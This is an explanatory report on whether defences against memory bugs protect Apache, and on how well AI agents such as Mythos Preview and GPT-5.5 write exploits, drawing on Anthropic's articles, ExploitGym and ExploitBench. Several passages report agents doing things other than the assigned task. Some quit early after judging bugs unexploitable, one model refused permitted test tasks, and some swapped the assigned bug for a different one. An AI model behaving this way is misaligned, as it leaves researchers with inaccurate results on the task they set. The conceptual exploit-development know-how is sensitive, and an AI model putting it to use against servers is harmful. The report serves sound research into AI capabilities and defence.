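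Petsios (2015) proposed a narrower remedy, *DynaGuard*, which gives each forked process a new canary. Functions already in progress hold copies of the old canary on the stack, so DynaGuard has to find and update those too. Linux has not made this standard, and a forked worker normally still inherits its parent's canary.

A server can also slow an attack by waiting before it replaces a crashed worker. If it waited 30 seconds each time and allowed no other attempts meanwhile, 4,000 crashes would take 33 hours instead of 20 minutes, and an average attack on 16 random bits would take more than 11 days. Even without the delay, an administrator can see from a burst of crashes that something is wrong.

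Shacham and colleagues doubted that alarms would be enough. Their attack took less than four minutes on average, so an administrator would have had little time to read the logs, let alone find the cause. An automatic monitor could shut the server down, but anyone able to trigger a crash could then keep the site offline. Blocking the sender's address does not help if the attack comes from thousands of hijacked computers. An attacker willing to go slower can also stay below the monitor's threshold, for example by causing nine crashes a minute if it reacts to ten.

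The objection to crash monitors is weaker on a modern system. At nine tries a minute, guessing 16 random bits takes about two and a half days on average, but guessing 28 bits takes about 28 years. A crash monitor that gave little protection in 2004 can therefore now rule out plain guessing. But an attack like Braille's that needs 4,000 requests would still take only about seven and a half hours at that rate.

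Since 2014, large distributions have started compiling network servers as position-independent code by default, so an attacker can no longer assume that the main program is at a fixed address. Recent processors can also check return addresses. But Apache still forks its workers, so the weakness that Braille exploited remains.

### Why information leaks became central

*Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR* (Hund, Willems and Holz, 2013) states that canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR together severely hinder the usual methods of exploitation if the system fully supports them and there is no information leak. It is hard to guarantee that a large C program has no such leak.

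A leak can come from a memory bug that reads too much instead of writing too much. For example, a server might copy 200 bytes into a reply when the requested item is only 50 bytes long. The other 150 could include part of another visitor's request, a canary or the address of a function. Because ASLR moves the C library as a whole, an attacker who obtains one address from it can locate the rest without making 134 million guesses.

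In 2002, a single bug that wrote to the wrong place in memory could be enough for an exploit. Because of these defences, an attack on a modern server often has to combine such a bug with an information leak. A leak that security teams might once have considered minor can therefore make another bug exploitable. Advisories generally rate bugs separately, so two bugs together can be more dangerous than either rating suggests.

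Leaks can do serious harm without any memory corruption. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, let a stranger read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory with each request. It affected many Apache servers that used OpenSSL for encrypted connections, and the leaked data could include passwords and private encryption keys.

A remote attacker sees only what the server sends back, so it is hard to make the server leak a memory address. But a leak is more useful when the server forks its workers, because an address leaked by one worker is also valid in the other workers and their replacements.

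### Checking where the processor goes

Canaries and ASLR both depend on a secret, but control-flow integrity still restricts where a program can jump even if the attacker knows its whole layout. Before the program jumps to an address stored in memory, a check confirms that the address is a legitimate destination at that point.

Precise checks on where a call may go can slow a program considerably. Looser checks slow it less but may allow a call to the start of any function, which leaves an attacker many functions to choose from. Precise checks are hard to apply to Apache because it calls its modules through stored addresses and the administrator chooses the modules only when setting up the server, so the compiler that builds the core does not know every valid destination.

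A shadow stack protects the return addresses of functions. The processor keeps a second copy of each address in memory that ordinary instructions cannot change, and compares the two copies when the function ends. If an overflow has altered the main copy, the program stops. Learning the correct address doesn't help the attacker, because writing it into the main copy would only make the function return normally.

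Modern Arm processors instead protect return addresses with pointer authentication, which attaches a cryptographic code to an address and checks it before use. For other jumps, both Arm and Intel processors can require the destination to carry a special marker. This gives attackers fewer destinations to choose from, but they can still use the marked ones.

The Debian 13 release notes (Debian, 2025) list these protections among the new features for Arm processors and for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. According to the notes, they turn on automatically if the hardware supports them. Upgrading therefore doesn't give these protections to an Apache server on a processor too old to support them. Even on newer hardware, the Debian version alone isn't enough to tell whether a particular Apache process is protected, because the modules and libraries it loads must also support the feature.

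None of these checks covers an attack that changes only the program's data and leaves its execution path intact, like the one on Dullien's toy server. In Apache, such an attack might change a length, a file name or a record of who has logged in.

### Memory tagging

Memory tagging directly detects bad memory accesses. On Arm processors that support it, each 16-byte piece of memory has a tag with 16 possible values, and the program's addresses carry tags too. The processor compares the two tags on each access and can stop the program if they differ. This can catch a heap overflow into a neighbouring block, and a use-after-free if the allocator changes the tag when it releases a block.

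With randomly chosen tags, a bad access has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so the processor would catch about 94% of single attempts. An attacker who could keep trying as new workers replaced the crashed ones would need 16 attempts on average to get past one check, so tagging works best when the server also reacts to crashes.

The tags take up about 3% of memory, and checking them slows the program somewhat. The larger obstacle for Apache is that current Intel and AMD servers lack the feature. Even on Arm, Linux programs have to request it, and Apache normally does not.

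Apache's memory pools would also weaken memory tagging. A pool obtains a large block from the system and divides it into smaller pieces. If the system's allocator assigns one tag to the whole block, tagging won't detect an overflow from one piece into the next. Apache's pool code would have to give the pieces separate tags to catch it.

### Limiting what a captured worker can do

If an exploit succeeds despite these defences, the worker's low-privilege account limits the damage. But an attacker who controls the worker can usually still read the site's files and the passwords its applications use for their databases. The attacker can also read the requests passing through the worker, and the worker's memory often contains the site's private encryption key. Controlling one worker may therefore be enough for an attacker who wants customer data.

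A sandbox restricts the worker further, for example by limiting the files it can open, the network connections it can make or the requests it can send to the operating system. Red Hat's distributions normally confine Apache with SELinux, a system of access rules that applies even to programs running as root. Debian relies more on the ordinary Unix account and leaves stricter rules to the administrator. Strict rules can block legitimate activity, such as a web application sending email, so administrators sometimes loosen them or switch them off.

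The evidence that isolation works is stronger for some forms than others. In *SoK*, a preprint on AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence for 15 proposed mitigations. They rated it moderate for compartmentalisation, which divides software into isolated parts. Their main example was Chrome, where reports of one type of bug that crossed the boundary between websites fell from nine to two in six months after Google isolated sites from each other. They rated the evidence weak for least privilege, which gives each component only the rights it needs, because they found no measured result. This does not show that low-privilege accounts fail.

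### Removing the bug class

The defences described so far are for programs that still contain memory bugs. A memory-safe language prevents most of these bugs by checking writes to buffers automatically and stopping a program from using memory after releasing it. When a bug is prevented this way, an attacker has no memory corruption to develop into an exploit, however much time or computing power they have.

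In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) gave the Google Android team's view of the older approach, which was to add protections around C and C++ code. These protections were essential, but they reduced performance a lot and took up much of developers' time while "still providing insufficient assurance". Attackers can also combine several memory bugs to get past a defence, so the remaining defences work better when there are fewer bugs.

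Android is the best-documented example of the change. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Vander Stoep reported that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Over those years, the Android team wrote a growing share of its new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust, and left much of the old C and C++ in place.

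Google also reported a continuing fall in the number of memory-safety bugs, so their share did not fall only because other kinds of bugs had become more common. It projected 36 memory-safety bugs for 2024, based on 27 found by September. Google acknowledged that its work on the safety of its existing C and C++ code in the same period may have contributed to the fall.

Vander Stoep also compared the rates of memory-safety vulnerabilities in the two kinds of code. Android's C and C++ had historically contained about 1,000 per million lines, while the team had found one potential vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. The exact ratio is unreliable because it rests on a single Rust bug, and researchers had had longer to examine the older code. Still, these factors would have to be enormous to explain a difference of more than a thousandfold.

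The one Rust bug was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. It was in code marked "unsafe", which Rust programmers use for operations that the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. The team fixed the bug before any public release, and found that Android's memory allocator had already made it unexploitable by placing inaccessible pages around large blocks. So the older defences are still useful in a program written mostly in Rust.

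Rust also fails to prevent many errors that don't involve memory. The URL-mapping flaw in Apache 2.4.49, for example, could have occurred in any language.

Apache is still written mostly in C. Lbath and colleagues rated the evidence for memory-safe languages as strong, but noted that it is about new code. Language models have so far translated C programs and libraries of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust, and Apache is far larger. Its many third-party modules also depend on its C interfaces, so even a complete translation of the core would leave C code running in many servers.

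## Three views on whether an AI agent can do it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its best agents can already write exploits for well-defended software with little or no human help. Critics think agents succeed mainly when defences are weak, someone has already described the bug, or an expert guides them. Hacktron, a security firm, argues that writing the exploit isn't what holds attackers back, because each target needs its own version and crime has costs that a model doesn't remove.

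Anthropic came to its position recently. As late as March 2026 it described its best public model as poor at writing exploits.

### How opinion changed in spring 2026

In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (6 March 2026), Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. It then produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, both in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. They concluded that the model was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", and that finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. They thought this gave defenders the advantage, but doubted it would last very long.

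On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 had almost never succeeded at writing exploits on its own, and that Mythos Preview was "in a different league". Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the Firefox test. All five people who wrote the March article also contributed to this one.

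The two articles describe different models, so the March conclusion about Opus 4.6 was still correct. Anthropic's abilities didn't change in the month between the articles either, because its staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, ten days before the March article. The company gave the new model only to selected partners, so everyone else still had models that were good at finding bugs but much worse at exploiting them.

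Outside analysts later confirmed much of the change. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). Most of those benchmarks measure exploit writing. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding bugs. Companies that used it reported many more vulnerabilities, but they had also begun spending far more on the search. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited C library, said he saw no evidence that the model found better bugs than earlier tools had.

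Epoch AI also explained why some observers had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

### The case that agents can already do it

Carlini and colleagues claim that Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser when a user tells it to. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave the agent a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the agent a different file, starting with the files that another run had rated most likely to contain bugs.

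According to the article, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find remote code execution bugs overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Separately, the researchers gave the model a list of 100 known memory bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote exploits for more than half of them. One of these took less than a day and cost under $2,000. These exploits let someone who already has an account on a machine become its administrator, which is a different problem from breaking into a web server over the network.

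Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic explain the results by describing exploit writing as "a mostly mechanical process" of linking well-understood primitives. Most human experts also reuse known techniques, so an agent can match them if it knows those techniques and keeps trying. Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for this work, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The researchers therefore expect later models to do better still.

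If they are right, some of the difficulties that protect servers matter less than they used to. A human expert may abandon a bug that would take weeks of adjustment, but an agent can work through the adjustments for little money. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that work mainly through "friction" to become considerably weaker. They make an exception for hard barriers, in which they include address randomisation and non-executable memory.

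Logan Graham, who leads the team, called the model "extremely autonomous" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues made the same case in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (22 May 2026), using results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym. They predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to 12 months, and that writing exploits would then require far less expertise.

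Calif, a security firm whose staff exploit software for a living, also supported this view. It used Claude to work on a heap overflow that Claude had found in nginx. *Claude + Humans vs nginx*, which Calif published on 10 April, opens by stating that it is "no longer surprising" that AI can find real vulnerabilities and write working exploits. Calif worked on the bug in partnership with Anthropic, so its account is not fully independent.

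The best evidence about web servers came in October 2026, when PHP's developers fixed two memory-safety flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a server under certain conditions. Calif had built exploits for them in August using both AI and human expertise. People had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA, a news site summarising a report in WIRED. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz, a security company owned by Google, told WIRED that an attacker could not have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". Wiz had found the flaws independently with AI tools, including Google's, and has an interest in presenting such tools as essential. Even so, the case resembles the Apache bug of 2002, in which competent people also underestimated what an attacker could do.

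### The case that agents still need help

In *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026, updated 21 April), the security blog flyingpenguin criticised Anthropic's best-known example, in which Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old stack overflow in the FreeBSD operating system. The blog first objects that the target was weak, because FreeBSD's kernel did not randomise its addresses and the function with the bug had no stack canary. Anthropic reports both facts in its own article. It also writes that it tested its exploits with all defences enabled, but that can only mean the defences the target has.

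The blog also questions whether the discovery was new. FreeBSD's faulty code shares an ancestor with code at MIT, where developers fixed the same mistake in 2007, so the model could have learned of the fix in training. This is possible, but the blog offers no evidence that the model remembered the fix, and remembering it would not have supplied an exploit for FreeBSD.

A third complaint is that Mythos Preview was not the only model capable of the feat. Three days after FreeBSD published its fix, Calif used the older Opus 4.6 to build working exploits for the same bug in about four hours. AISLE, a startup, found that all eight of the open-weight models it tested could detect the bug. But detecting it was easier than exploiting it, and one of those models rated the bug's severity perfectly but labeled it unexploitable. Carlini and colleagues add that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to exploit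 the bug, while Mythos Preview did not.

This complaint weakens Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was exceptional. It does much less to weaken the claim that agents can write exploits, because an older, public model also wrote one with some help. The objection about weak defences is harder to dismiss.

Anthropic's own results support this view. Mythos Preview found memory bugs in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defences. All the model's working Linux exploits required the attacker to already have an account. An attacker on a web server usually starts without one, so the failed remote attempts are the closer comparison for Apache.

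flyingpenguin also questioned the phrase "fully autonomously". Nicholas Carlini replied by email that he had written the software that directed the agent, prepared the FreeBSD environment and started the run. Mythos Preview then found the bug, and in a second arrangement of the same kind it wrote the exploit. The blog's author accepted this account but maintained that most readers would have imagined a more independent agent. The two men now seem to agree on what happened, and differ over whether building the agent's workspace counts as helping it.

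Calif's experience with nginx shows a kind of help that is harder to build into a workspace. Three of its researchers worked with Claude in separate sessions. Claude pursued the most powerful result the bug allowed, even though it required conditions that few real servers would meet. The researchers suggested a weaker result that needed fewer conditions, and later asked whether one of the original conditions was necessary. Calif credits those two steps with making the bug dangerous in practice, but acknowledges that Claude might have done better if someone had explained how a test container differs from a server run by strangers. Chance also played a part, because when two researchers gave Claude the same idea, it told one that the idea was impossible and wrote a working exploit for the other on the first try.

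The firm therefore provides evidence for both sides. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 5 August 2026) describes using an OpenAI agent to do in under an hour what would take a skilled attacker a few weeks. Its motto is "You can outsource the hacking, but not the understanding." The work began after the attacker could already run code on the server, so it provides little evidence about memory bugs.

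Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher who found the PHP flaws, warned in October that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". He told The Times that the case showed AI could find such flaws, but that understanding them had also taken a person like him, according to Fakti.bg's *Напуснал училище на 13 г. хакер спаси интернет от глобална катастрофа* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. At first he was not sure the tool was right.

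Dan Lorenc, whose team distributes builds of PHP, offered a counterexample to Austin's warning about prompts. He said the team had found the same issue in one night by asking a frontier model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". But one of the original researchers had already told them that something in PHP was coming, according to Lorenc's statement in *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026). Knowing which program to search, and that the search will succeed, is a considerable advantage. Austin's warning and Lorenc's reply are both about finding a bug, so they don't settle how much help an agent needs to exploit it.

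### The case that something else limits attacks

Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* begins with the situation in late October 2026, when millions of PHP servers were vulnerable and attackers had made a great many attempts on them, but almost no break-ins had been confirmed. Some security professionals concluded that vendors and AI companies had exaggerated the danger.

Hacktron disagrees. It considers the bug real and reliably exploitable, but says that adapting an exploit to each target takes serious skill from a person or an AI. An attacker has to send web requests to work out which build of PHP a server runs, what software stands in front of it, and how the server behaves when something fails. Many circulating exploits do not work, and those that do rarely work on another setup.

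This protects servers less when many of them are alike. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) agrees that an attacker needs the exact version and build, but points out that many of the vulnerable servers run the same one. An attacker could adapt the exploit once for a common build and reuse it, much as the Slapper worm of 2002 relied on similar Linux systems.

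Hacktron also argues that stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell, and that an attack takes organisation and risks prison. Cryptocurrency and access tokens for AI models are easier to turn into cash, which the author thinks may explain a recent series of attacks on companies that serve AI developers. He believes a determined attacker with current models could probably compromise most of the 500 largest American companies, but notes that nothing close to that is happening.

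But he also suspects that attackers lack the right models. OpenAI and Anthropic vet and monitor access to their strongest systems for security work, and in Hacktron's test the frontier models could adapt a PHP2Shell exploit but the open-weight models could not. If that explains the lack of attacks, then the difficulty of writing an exploit does limit attackers who don't have a frontier model. Hacktron offers both explanations as hypotheses. It also sells security services, so it benefits if customers believe the threat is real.

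Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave a figure that fits Hacktron's view. In an AFP interview published by Khaleej Times as *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he said that attackers have historically exploited 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities and that nothing indicates this share is rising, but that they now do so within hours or days instead of months. He also expects many more new vulnerabilities. If the number triples and the share stays at 5%, attackers will exploit three times as many.

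The puzzle may not last. Hacktron noted that by 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not listed either PHP flaw as exploited. CISA then listed both, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Adel Karimi of the company Perplexity had recorded attackers running code on decoy servers, or honeypots. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said that these decoys offered attackers favourable conditions, but that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. The lack of confirmed break-ins in the first week is therefore weak evidence either way.

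### What would settle the disagreement

Four questions divide these views, and different evidence bears on each.

The best test of how defences affect success rates gives one agent the same bugs with defences on and off. ExploitGym did this with Mythos Preview, which lost most of its exploits for ordinary programs when defences were on. If later agents keep most of theirs, the critics will lose their main argument. If the losses stay this large, Anthropic's claim will hold mainly for poorly defended targets and for the minority of bugs that get past the defences.

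**How much did people contribute?** Complete logs would help most, because they show who chose the target, what hints the agent received and how many runs failed. The story of the engineers who woke up to a working exploit would be more persuasive if it included how many nights produced nothing. Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence in April because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no fix. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the files so that it can later prove it had them. A fingerprint does not show that an exploit works or who helped to write it. If novices could repeat the results with one short instruction, the critics would have to concede part of their argument. Logs showing that an expert had to help the agent through each critical step would count against Anthropic.

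Agents' successes so far may not extend to real web servers. Most were in browsers, operating systems and small programs, where an attacker usually gets more feedback than from a remote server. If an agent exploited a memory bug in a default installation of Apache or nginx, over the network and on builds it had not seen, that would answer most doubts. Repeated failures by the best agents on recently fixed Apache bugs would support the critics. But researchers publish failures less often than successes, so the public record probably makes agents look better than they are.

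**Do laboratory exploits become attacks?** Cheng and colleagues' forecast implies that models like Mythos Preview will be widely available between November 2026 and May 2027. If attackers get such models and break-ins through memory bugs soon become much more common, then a lack of skill was holding them back. If these break-ins are still rare after investigators have had months to find them, Hacktron's argument about the costs of crime will look much stronger.

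## How often agents succeed in controlled tests, with and without defences

In May 2026, Mythos Preview, the best agent in ExploitGym, exploited about one in six real bugs with defences off and about one in twenty with them on. In ExploitBench the same month, it achieved code execution on 18 of 41 bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with defences on. The two research teams chose different kinds of bugs and gave the agents different help, so neither rate applies directly to Apache.

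### ExploitGym with defences off

Wang and colleagues collected 898 bugs that developers had already fixed: 520 in userspace programs (those that run outside the operating system's core) written in C or C++, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The userspace bugs come from 161 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on many automatically generated inputs and records the crashes. Bugs from OSS-Fuzz already had an input that triggered them. For bugs found in other ways, such as by reading the code, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the inputs and then checked them by hand.

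Each agent had one attempt at each bug, with a two-hour limit. It received the triggering input but not the developers' fix. The researchers ran the models with their safety filters off so the scores would reflect ability. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic itself ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

In the table, the number before each arrow is how many bugs the agent exploited with defences off, and the number after it is how many of those it could still exploit with defences on.

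| Model | Userspace (520 bugs) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 | 12 → 0 |
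| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 4 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 → 0 |

Some of the scores are low because agents quit early. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after judging a bug unexploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per bug and exploited fewer bugs than the older Opus 4.6, which averaged 67 minutes. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds even with the filters off.

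The strongest agents were more likely than the others to run out of time. Mythos Preview hit the two-hour limit on 24% of the bugs and GPT-5.5 on 36%. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well after the second hour, with no clear levelling off. Opus 4.6 produced about 15 exploits in the first half-hour and then almost stopped.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exploited the same 91 bugs, while only Mythos Preview exploited another 56 and only GPT-5.5 another 26. Across all the models, including the six-hour runs, agents exploited 239 of the 898 bugs. An attacker who can use several models, or try again, would therefore exploit more bugs than any single row of the table shows.

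Nobody knows how many of the 898 bugs are exploitable, because the researchers did not have a known exploit for every bug. At least 239 are exploitable with defences off, since at least one agent exploited each of them. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the bugs and 66% of those 239, so its success rate on exploitable bugs is somewhere between the two figures.

The scores also leave out many cases in which an agent ran unauthorised code. Mythos Preview obtained the secret value on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, but the judge rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's results and 90 of GPT-5.5's because the agent had used a different bug from the one assigned. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it decided that the assigned bug was hopeless and searched the program for another.

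The judge's stricter count is the right one for a developer who wants to know how dangerous one particular bug is. The higher count is closer to what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker doesn't care which bug works. But the test programs were old versions, and developers may since have fixed many of the other bugs that the agents found, which would leave an attacker fewer alternatives on an up-to-date server.

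Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 runs, including 28 in which the agent had used the wrong bug. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The judge based on Claude, which was the only judge for Mythos Preview's runs, wrongly accepted two of the 28. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false, which hardly changes the result.

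GPT-5.5's runs averaged about $35 per bug, including failures. That comes to roughly $31,000 for the whole set, or about $260 for each working exploit.

### The same bugs with defences on

Wang and colleagues then switched on standard defences and reran each agent on the tasks it had succeeded at. For userspace programs, the defences were stack canaries and address randomisation with position-independent code. Apache normally has both on a current Linux distribution.

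Mythos Preview exploited 25 of its 107 userspace bugs again (23%), and GPT-5.5 exploited 10 of its 71 (14%). With numbers this small, the gap between the models could be due to chance. Mythos Preview's 25 are just under 5% of all 520 userspace bugs, and GPT-5.5's 10 are about 2%.

These figures probably understate what the agents could do. The researchers did not retest bugs that an agent had failed to exploit with defences off, even if it had failed through bad luck or lack of time. Each score also comes from a single attempt, and the 520 bugs probably include many that nobody could exploit.

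The 23% may also make the defences look more effective than they are, because an agent that exploits a bug once can fail on the next attempt even if the target hasn't changed. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded on two of three attempts at the bugs it could exploit. If it were equally consistent in ExploitGym, rerunning the 107 bugs with defences still off would have produced about 71 exploits. The 25 it managed with defences on would be 35% of that number. This estimate is rough because the two benchmarks use different bugs, and checking it would require a second run with defences off.

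Other features of the test, such as the ready-made triggering input and the unlimited resets, make the agents look more capable than they would be against a real server.

The effect of defences on V8 exploits varied widely by model. With defences restored, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 exploits (45%), GPT-5.5 kept three of 27, and GPT-5.4 kept none of 15. One of GPT-5.4's lost exploits began with an input that crashed only a special debugging version of V8 and did no visible harm to the normal one. The agent developed that input into code execution, but could no longer do so after the researchers restored the defences.

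### V8 with its normal defences

Lee and Brumley kept V8's defences on from the start and tested nine models. They gave the agents the developers' fix for each of the 41 bugs, but no input that triggered the bug. Each agent made three attempts at each bug, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The table covers Mythos Preview and the four public models that got furthest, and shows the number of bugs on which each model reached each stage in at least one attempt.

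| Model | Triggered the bug | Gained a primitive inside V8's sandbox | Gained one outside it | Redirected the processor | Ran chosen code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other four public models gained a primitive inside the sandbox on at most three bugs. Every public model could reach the faulty code on nearly all the bugs, and most could trigger at least a third of them, but the sandbox stopped almost all of their exploits. When Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox, it usually went on to run code.

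GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one bug when it ran through Codex, OpenAI's own command-line tool, instead of the plain software that Lee and Brumley used for every model. That attempt took 165 turns and cost $17.80. A week after the preprint, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the benchmark's public scoreboard listed one other model with code execution on two bugs, also through a company's own tool.

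Lee and Brumley found that the public models' attempts stalled at all stages of the turn budget, so running out of turns was not the main cause of failure. The researchers concluded that the models lacked some of the reasoning the task required. Reminders to keep going did not help much. With them, GPT-5.5 gained a primitive inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13 but never redirected the processor, and Mythos Preview ran code on 16 bugs instead of 18. Mythos Preview's successes with and without reminders covered 21 bugs in total.

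Each Mythos Preview attempt cost $204 on average. Three attempts at each of the 41 bugs would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 bugs it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these bugs against the version of V8 in use at the time.

At least one of the exploits was also unusually reliable. For that bug, Mythos Preview followed the route that Lee had privately rejected as too complex. Cheng and colleagues report that its exploit worked almost every time, while public exploits for the same bug had worked only some of the time. They point out that this reliability is valuable because an attacker may get only one try.

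The same model's success rate on the same engine can be five times as high in one reasonable test as in another. Mythos Preview's success rate on V8 with defences on was 44% in ExploitBench but only 9% in ExploitGym, where it exploited 17 of the V8 bugs. Agents in ExploitBench had the fix and three attempts, which probably explains part of the difference. The choice of bugs probably matters too, because every bug in ExploitBench qualifies for Google's bounty, whereas many of ExploitGym's were found by automatic testing. Wang and colleagues found that agents exploited the bugs from automatic testing less often than those reported by people.

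### Anthropic's own tests

The largest gap between two models was in Anthropic's test on Firefox 147, where Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview came close in another 29 attempts, in which it gained control of a processor register (a small store for values the processor is using) but did not run code. The test targeted only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox.

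The 181 exploits are successful attempts, not different bugs. *Section 3*, a set of independent notes on Anthropic's system card for the model, describes a Firefox 147 test with 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each, or 250 in all. If the 181 successes came from those attempts, the success rate was 72%, but a few easily exploited bugs could account for many of the successes. The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6, but much weaker evidence of how many bugs Mythos Preview could exploit in other software.

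In another Anthropic test, the agents had to find the bugs themselves. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a program accepts input, in about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control over which code the processor runs next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades, a handful at the next two, and ten at the highest, all in fully patched software.

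Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a rate of about 0.14%, far below the 21% of userspace bugs that Mythos Preview exploited in ExploitGym with defences off. Most of the 7,000 places tested may contain no serious bug, so the low rate is weak evidence about skill at writing exploits. But an attacker who doesn't have a particular bug in mind faces the same odds. The ten successes also only redirected the processor, which is a step short of running code the attacker has chosen.

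Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a bug in a virtual machine monitor but failed to produce a working exploit for it. A virtual machine monitor is the software that keeps different customers' systems apart on a shared cloud computer, and the bug let a customer's system write outside its own memory.

In their May 2026 article, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the best models in February could "only barely" develop exploits in simulations with most defences off. Opus 4.6's scores in ExploitGym fit that description. They also report that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability in an updated test on smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain). Those vulnerabilities are logic errors, so the result has little bearing on memory bugs in C.

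### Scores published since May

By September 2026, newer models had exceeded Mythos Preview's results. The table gives the percentages from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new flagship model, which replaced GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5.1 is the less restricted version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% |
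| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | not given |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench with bugs from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | not given |

Mythos Preview scored 17% in the original ExploitGym test, so the best result more than doubled in about four months, but the test conditions also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised benchmark of 869 bugs, 502 of them in userspace programs. OpenAI limited how much text its models could generate but not how long they could run, whereas the original agents had to stop after two hours.

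OpenAI does not state whether the defences were on when Astra scored 42%. The benchmark's main setting has them off, so the score is probably comparable to Mythos Preview's 17% without defences, not its 5% with them. A more useful figure for Apache would be the share of these exploits that Astra can still achieve with the defences on, but OpenAI does not report it.

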